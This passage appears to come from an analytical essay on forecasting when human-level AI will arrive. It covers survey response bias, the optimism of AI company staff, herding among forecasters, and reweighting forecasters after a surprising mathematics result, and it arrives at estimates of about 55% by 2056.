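Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the best AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on standard questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers don't yet know how well this skill carries over to other kinds of question. Nobody can yet grade thirty-year forecasts about AI made with modern methods, so neither people nor AI systems have a track record of making them.

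### Who answers and what they have to gain

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. With a response rate of 15%, the other 85% could in principle hold quite different views. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts took the precautions of paying respondents, describing the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and comparing those who answered with those who didn't. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond and expected human-level AI earlier, so their underrepresentation made the forecast slightly too late. Of the people who answered any question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because they disliked the topic.

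AI Digest recruited forecasters mainly through social media and its own newsletter. Their answers show what people who follow AI closely expect, but they are weak evidence of what researchers in general think.

Employees of AI companies have more obvious reasons for optimism. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey conducted for Anthropic, found that 91% of the company's staff and 39% of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but 5% of American workers, think AI could by then do at least 80% of their current work.

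Staff at AI companies benefit if investors and customers believe in rapid progress, and people who already believe in it are more likely to apply for these jobs. But they may also know more. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff and 26% of the public said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. The staff's jobs may suit AI better, in which case they could be right about their own work but misjudge how much AI helps in other jobs.

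The track record of company leaders suggests how to correct for their bias. In January 2025 they predicted AGI in two to five years. If it takes one to three times as long as they predicted, as Todd's six-to-18-month rule implies, AGI would arrive between 2027 and 2040. Nobody has tested that rule on forecasts longer than a year or so, but for AGI to arrive after 2056, it would have to take more than six times as long as even their five-year forecast.

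Herding is harder to detect. Metaculus users can see the average forecast before making their own, and researchers who answer surveys alone still read the same papers and news. If *n* forecasters make errors of similar size and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.2, the 2,778 researchers of 2023 are worth about five. The real correlation is unknown, but the mathematics forecasts show that large groups can be wrong in the same direction.

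LEAP's results may also reflect some herding. The panel twice rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology as important as electricity. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them halved. The superforecasters may have followed the experts, or both groups may have responded to the same news.

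### What a bad miss implies for 2056

The mathematics result took 21 months, about a seventeenth of the 29 years researchers had forecast in December 2024. Shortening every forecast by the same factor would be a mistake. It would cut the 24-year wait for "all tasks" to 17 months, meaning machines would have overtaken people at everything in early 2025, which did not happen. Researchers were wrong about mathematics partly because AI learns fastest where a program can check the answer, which isn't possible in much professional work.

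A better use of the miss is to give more weight to the people who were less surprised. When LEAP's experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a quarter of them said at least 81% and another quarter said at most 30%. Since AI has now solved one, someone who said 81% should get 81/30, or 2.7 times, as much weight as someone who said 30%. If the first person gives human-level AI a 70% chance by 2056 and the second gives it 35%, their average is 52.5% with equal weights and about 60% with the new weights.

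This increase of about eight points is probably close to the maximum, because it is calculated by assuming that the people who were right about mathematics are also the ones who expect human-level AI soon. Epoch AI found almost no such connection in 2025. Forecasters who expected human-level machines after 2030 scored only slightly better than those who expected them by then. Using half of the increase is a reasonable compromise, and would raise LEAP's forecast for 2056 from 48% to 52%.

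Small changes between surveys deserve even less weight. The predicted date for automating all occupations moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023. Metaculus's median forecast was about 50 years away in 2020, fell to 2031 by early 2025, and rose to 2033 over the following year. Less than two years before AI solved a famous mathematical problem, the researchers' predicted date for that milestone moved four years later.

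LEAP's forecast is also a little low for the threshold used here, because its definition requires AGI to be cheap enough and most of the panel to agree that it exists. Adding a few percentage points for this brings the figure to about 55% by 2056, and the same corrections give about 70% by 2076. The 2056 figure is almost the same as the 56% derived from trends and objections, so it gives no reason to change that estimate, but it isn't independent confirmation because the experts had seen much of the same evidence.

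The surveys are less useful for forecasting transhuman AI. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers thought there was about a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion once machines could do all tasks. This matches the 50% chance of strong feedback used in the 38% estimate, but few of these researchers specialise in forecasting how quickly AI could improve itself.
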